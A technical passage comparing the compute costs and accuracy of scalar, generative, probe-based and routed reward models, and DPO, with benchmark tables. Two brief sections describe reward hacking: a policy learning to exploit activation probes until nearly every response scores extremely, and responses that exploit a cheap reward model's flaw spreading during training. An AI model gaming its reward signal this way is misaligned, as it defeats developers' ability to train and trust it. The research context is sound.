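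The difference in time is larger. In the hypothetical training step with 16,000 responses, each token took four times as long to write as to read, because writing used the accelerators a quarter as efficiently. The eight assessments would therefore take (4,000 + 4 × 8,000)/4,000 = 9 times as long as one reading. Scoring would rise from 9 accelerator-hours per step to 81, more than the 72 for all the other stages combined.

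Measured speed differences between scalar and generative reward models vary widely. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that generative models were about five times slower in relatively controlled settings. In one of these, scoring 1,000 samples took 18.7 seconds with a scalar model and 92.5 seconds with a generative one. In another study covered by the survey, the gap was more than a hundredfold, with the generative model writing thousands of tokens per task.

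Jiao and colleagues timed single judgements on two H100 GPUs:

| Model | Type | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | Scalar | 0.015 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 0.25 |
| RM-R1, 7B | Generative, one turn | 5.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Generative, one turn | 10.3 |
| Jiao and colleagues, 8B | Generative, two turns | 9.5 |
| Jiao and colleagues, 14B | Generative, two turns | 15.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, the generative model took 340 times as long as the scalar one. Even a scalar model with 70 billion parameters was 38 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter generative one. These figures measure the time taken to produce one verdict. A server that generates many assessments at once would use its accelerators more efficiently, which may partly explain why the fivefold figure is so much lower.

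Pairwise judging multiplies the compute again. Ranking 16 responses by comparing every pair takes 16 × 15/2 = 120 judgements, whereas a scalar model needs only 16 scores. At 1,000 tokens per judgement, that is 120,000 generated tokens, or 7,500 per response. Language models' judgements also tend to depend on the order of the responses in the prompt, so a careful developer runs each comparison in both orders, which doubles the total to 240 judgements.

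A knockout tournament finds a winner among 16 responses in only 15 judgements, which is enough for best-of-N. But Liu and colleagues warn that the winner can depend on how the responses are paired, since a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward for every response, while a knockout identifies just the best one.

A pairwise judge can supply these rewards without scoring any response on its own. Some algorithms use only the gap between a response's score and the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. With K responses, this gap is

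A_i = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ (r_i − r_j), summed over the other responses j

The formula uses only differences between scores, which a pairwise model estimates directly. How a developer combines the verdicts can matter as much as their number. *RRC* (2026) describes a method that builds rewards from rankings. Its trained policy reached 36.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.1% for a strengthened baseline with a matched amount of judging.

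### What the extra computing buys

The cleanest test compares the same network's verdicts with and without a written assessment. Zhu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give a first verdict as a single token, then write a reflection and a final verdict. They tested it on RewardBench, RM-Bench (which has subtle errors and misleading styles) and JudgeBench (which has difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code).

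| When the model reflects | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Always | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

After reinforcement learning that rewarded reflections ending in the correct verdict, reflection added 6 points on average, mostly on the two harder tests. The gain was smaller without this training. Before any training on preferences, reflection raised the same Qwen3 model's average from 71.9 to 73.8, and after supervised training on the correct verdicts, it added only 0.4 points.

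Repeating the assessment has brought smaller gains. DeepSeek-GRM, a pointwise model with 27 billion parameters, samples several assessments and can use a second network, MetaRM, to decide which to count. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists DeepSeek-GRM at 88.5 on RewardBench without MetaRM and 90.4 with it, and at 60.4 and 63.2 on PPE Correctness, a test of objective correctness. Jiao and colleagues list it at 86.0 on RewardBench, apparently for a single assessment. Voting over 32 assessments raised the accuracy of J1, a pairwise model with 70 billion parameters, from 72.9% to 73.7% on PPE Correctness.

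If J1's errors were independent each time it judged a pair, a majority of about 30 votes would be right more than 99% of the time. The actual gain was only 0.8 points, so the model mostly makes the same mistake each time it judges the same pair. Voting removes only the random part of its error, as it does with human labellers.

Small scalar models trained on better data have matched or beaten generative models on most of these tests. The table combines results from three papers.

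| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | Generative | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | – |
| Jiao and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Generative | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3 14B | Generative | 92.8 | 84.2 | – | 71.6 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Llama 8B | Scalar | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 80.0 |

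Jiao et al. and Zhu et al. each report the best results among the models they compared, but neither comparison includes the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which came out before both papers. The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, since both models started from Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. The scalar model scores higher on RewardBench, much higher on RMB and slightly lower on RM-Bench. Small gaps mean little here, because the three papers report RM-Bench scores of 70.9, 73.8 and 75.4 for the same 70-billion-parameter scalar model.

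These results show that better training data can improve a reward model more than having it write hundreds of tokens per judgement, and a developer pays for the data only once. They don't show that the scalar design is better in itself, because Skywork's models learned from 26 million curated comparisons, while the generative models learned from a far smaller mixture of public datasets. A fair test would train both kinds on the same 26 million comparisons.

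On RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.1, compared with 77.2 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 76.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two general language models acting as judges. Most purpose-built generative reward models have no published score in that comparison. JudgeBench gives a clearer picture of what reasoning adds:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding |
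|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Llama 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |

The scalar model was better on knowledge and mathematics, and the reasoning models were much better on logic and code. A scalar model computes its score in one pass, so it can't trace a program line by line, while a reasoning model can write out as many steps as it needs. These judges date from early 2025. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, so the reasoning models' lead on logic and code is probably larger now.

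A more accurate reward model is worth its extra cost only if it also improves the policy. In *SHE* (2025), a project on e-commerce search, adding a scalar reward model to training raised the macro F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 77.04 to 77.31. A generative reward model raised it to 77.66. The difference of 0.35 points is small, though it might justify the cost for a very large shop.

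### Smaller judges and shorter judgements

One way to reduce inference cost is *distillation*, which trains a small model on a large model's judgements. The developer runs the large model once, when preparing the data, and then scores with the small, faster one. Skywork's reward models are a partial example, but their language-model labels helped little without human guidance, so distilling an unaided judge may achieve much less.

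Skywork also trained models of several sizes on the same data. Among the Qwen3 versions, going from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 13 and lowered the RewardBench 2 average from 78.2 to 61.3. The loss was 5 points on mathematics but 22 on factual accuracy, probably because a small network has less room to store facts. It was largest, at 39 points, on questions with several equally good answers. Still, the version with 1.7 billion parameters had a higher average over seven benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

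A distilled model can also go out of date as the policy's responses change. Wang and colleagues had this problem with the small network they had trained to predict how well an assessment matched human reasons, so they kept retraining it alongside the model it scored. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%.

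Another option is to keep the judge and shorten what it writes. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) replaces the written assessment with a short series of internal vectors, which the model computes one after another without turning them into words. When the researchers forced this model and an ordinary generative one to take exactly 50 steps each, their running times differed by less than 2%, so the saving comes entirely from taking fewer steps. But nobody can read the model's reasons directly, and recovering them takes a separate process.

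### Reading the policy's own activations

A policy computes many internal values, called activations, as it generates text. A *probe* is a small formula that predicts something from these values, so it can score the policy's output without running a second network. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward the individual steps of an agent, a model that completes tasks through a series of actions such as searches and calls to other software.

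Their first probe computes σ(w · h + b) from the representation h of the step's last token, much as a scalar reward model does. When earlier steps contained a mistake, this probe tended to score a step that continued the mistake above one that corrected it. It had learned to detect whether a step fitted the earlier steps, which is a good sign of correctness only if those were right. The researchers added a second probe that uses the policy's attention, the record of which earlier tokens the policy drew on. This probe was more reliable after a mistake, and the combination ranked correct steps above incorrect ones better than either kind of probe alone.

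Scoring a step with the probes took about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with about 500 for a call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model used as a judge. Scoring 20,000 steps in a training run would take 4 seconds with probes, or 2.8 hours with judge calls made one after another. Training the probes required 1,600 labelled trajectories and took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Training with probes instead of the judge did not make the policies worse. On ToolBench, a test of using software tools, the policy trained with probes succeeded on 45.0% of tasks, compared with 42.0% for the one trained with the judge and 38.8% for one rewarded only for the final result. On another test, GTA, the figures were 24.9%, 23.9% and 18.5%, but the difference between the first two is too small to be meaningful with only 53 scored tasks.

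But probes have not replaced reward models for chat. These probes learned to predict whether a step was correct, a narrower task than predicting which of two answers people prefer. They also work only on the policy whose activations they were trained on, and the policy can learn to exploit them. At higher learning rates, nearly every response soon got an extreme score, and task success fell sharply. Kim and colleagues avoided this by using a very low learning rate and limiting how extreme the scores could be.

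### Sending only the hard cases to a large judge

Many comparisons are easy, and a model that uses little compute can decide them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter pairwise model on the 6,766 training comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference. The model outputs a number without generating any text. When its uncertainty about a pair was too high, the system sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1.

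A better judge helps little with pairs that people disagree on, so Xu and colleagues measured how far each pair's representation was from the training data and sent the most distant pairs to the judge. The table compares RM-Bench accuracy under this method with accuracy when the same number of pairs is chosen at random.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, most uncertain pairs |
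|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending only 44% of the pairs to the judge saved nearly half the time but lost 6 of the 20 points that the judge could add. On the easier RewardBench, sending a similar share gave 91.6% accuracy, compared with the judge's own 92.3%. The uncertain pairs took the judge longer than random ones, so time fell by less than the number of calls did.

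Sending pairs to the judge had a modest effect on trained policies. The policy won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena Hard with no judge, 29.8% when 18% of pairs went to the judge, and 28.5% when about the same number of pairs were sent at random.

Zhu and colleagues built the same idea into a single network. Their model gives a first verdict and stops if the log odds of that verdict are at least 5, a probability of at least 99.3%. Otherwise it writes a reflection. This approach averaged 81.1%, keeping about 70% of the gain from always reflecting. Some of the remaining loss must come from mistakes the model makes with high confidence, which a confidence threshold can't catch.

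Such mistakes could become more common during reinforcement learning. If the cheap model confidently overrates some kind of response, those responses never go to the expensive judge, and training makes them more frequent. Measuring each response's distance from the training data gives some protection, because responses that exploit a flaw are often unusual. Also sending the judge a small random sample would show how often the cheap model is confidently wrong.

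### Scoring while the policy is still writing

A developer can also keep the same judge and reduce the delay by scoring finished responses while the policy is still writing longer ones. Jiao and colleagues argue that such *asynchronous* training stops a slow reward model from holding up the policy, but they do not measure the effect. *RRC* likewise runs several copies of its judge in parallel while it updates the policy.

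The overlap shortens the wait but doesn't eliminate it or reduce the computing, and the judge needs its own accelerators. If generation takes 40 seconds and a judgement takes 10, a judge with enough accelerators can score every response completed in the first 30 seconds before generation ends, but judging the last response still adds 10 seconds. A pairwise judge has to wait for both responses in a pair, and an algorithm that compares each response with its group's average has to wait for the whole group.

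Removing the remaining delay requires the policy to start generating new responses before the update from the last batch is complete. It then learns from responses generated by a slightly older version of itself. A small lag usually does little harm, but a long one makes training less stable because the responses no longer show what the current policy would do.

### Training without a reward model

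*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) avoids the cost of scoring by training the policy on the comparisons themselves. Several of the experiments described earlier, including those in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, trained their policies directly on comparisons in this general way. DPO starts from the formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

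r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Any policy can therefore serve as its own reward model, which scores a response by how much more likely the policy is to write it than the starting policy was. The unknown c(x) cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison becomes

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

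Suppose training has made the chosen response twice as likely as it was at the start and the rejected response half as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5) = 0.14, and the predicted probability of the label is 53%. The loss is still high, so training continues to increase the margin.

DPO needs no separate reward model or value network and, most importantly, no generation during training. Each training step only computes the policy's probabilities for the two responses and updates its parameters. The starting policy's probabilities can be computed in a single pass in advance. Srivastava and Aggarwal report that DPO is much simpler than PPO with a reward model and has matched or beaten it on tasks such as summarisation and controlling a text's sentiment.

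A developer who uses DPO mainly gives up a cheap way to score new responses. A reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons can score millions of responses that the policy writes later, including kinds that no labeller has seen. Basic DPO learns only from the 10,000 pairs, which go out of date as the policy changes. The developer can add pairs of new responses, but someone has to label them. If a reward model or a language-model judge does the labelling, the developer again has to pay for scoring.

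The policy's implicit scores are a poor substitute for a reward model. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which reward models derived from DPO generalised worse than ordinary ones to responses from a different policy, losing up to 7% in accuracy. Computing an implicit score also requires a pass through both the trained policy and the starting one, so scoring responses for best-of-N takes about twice as much compute as with a scalar reward model of the same size.
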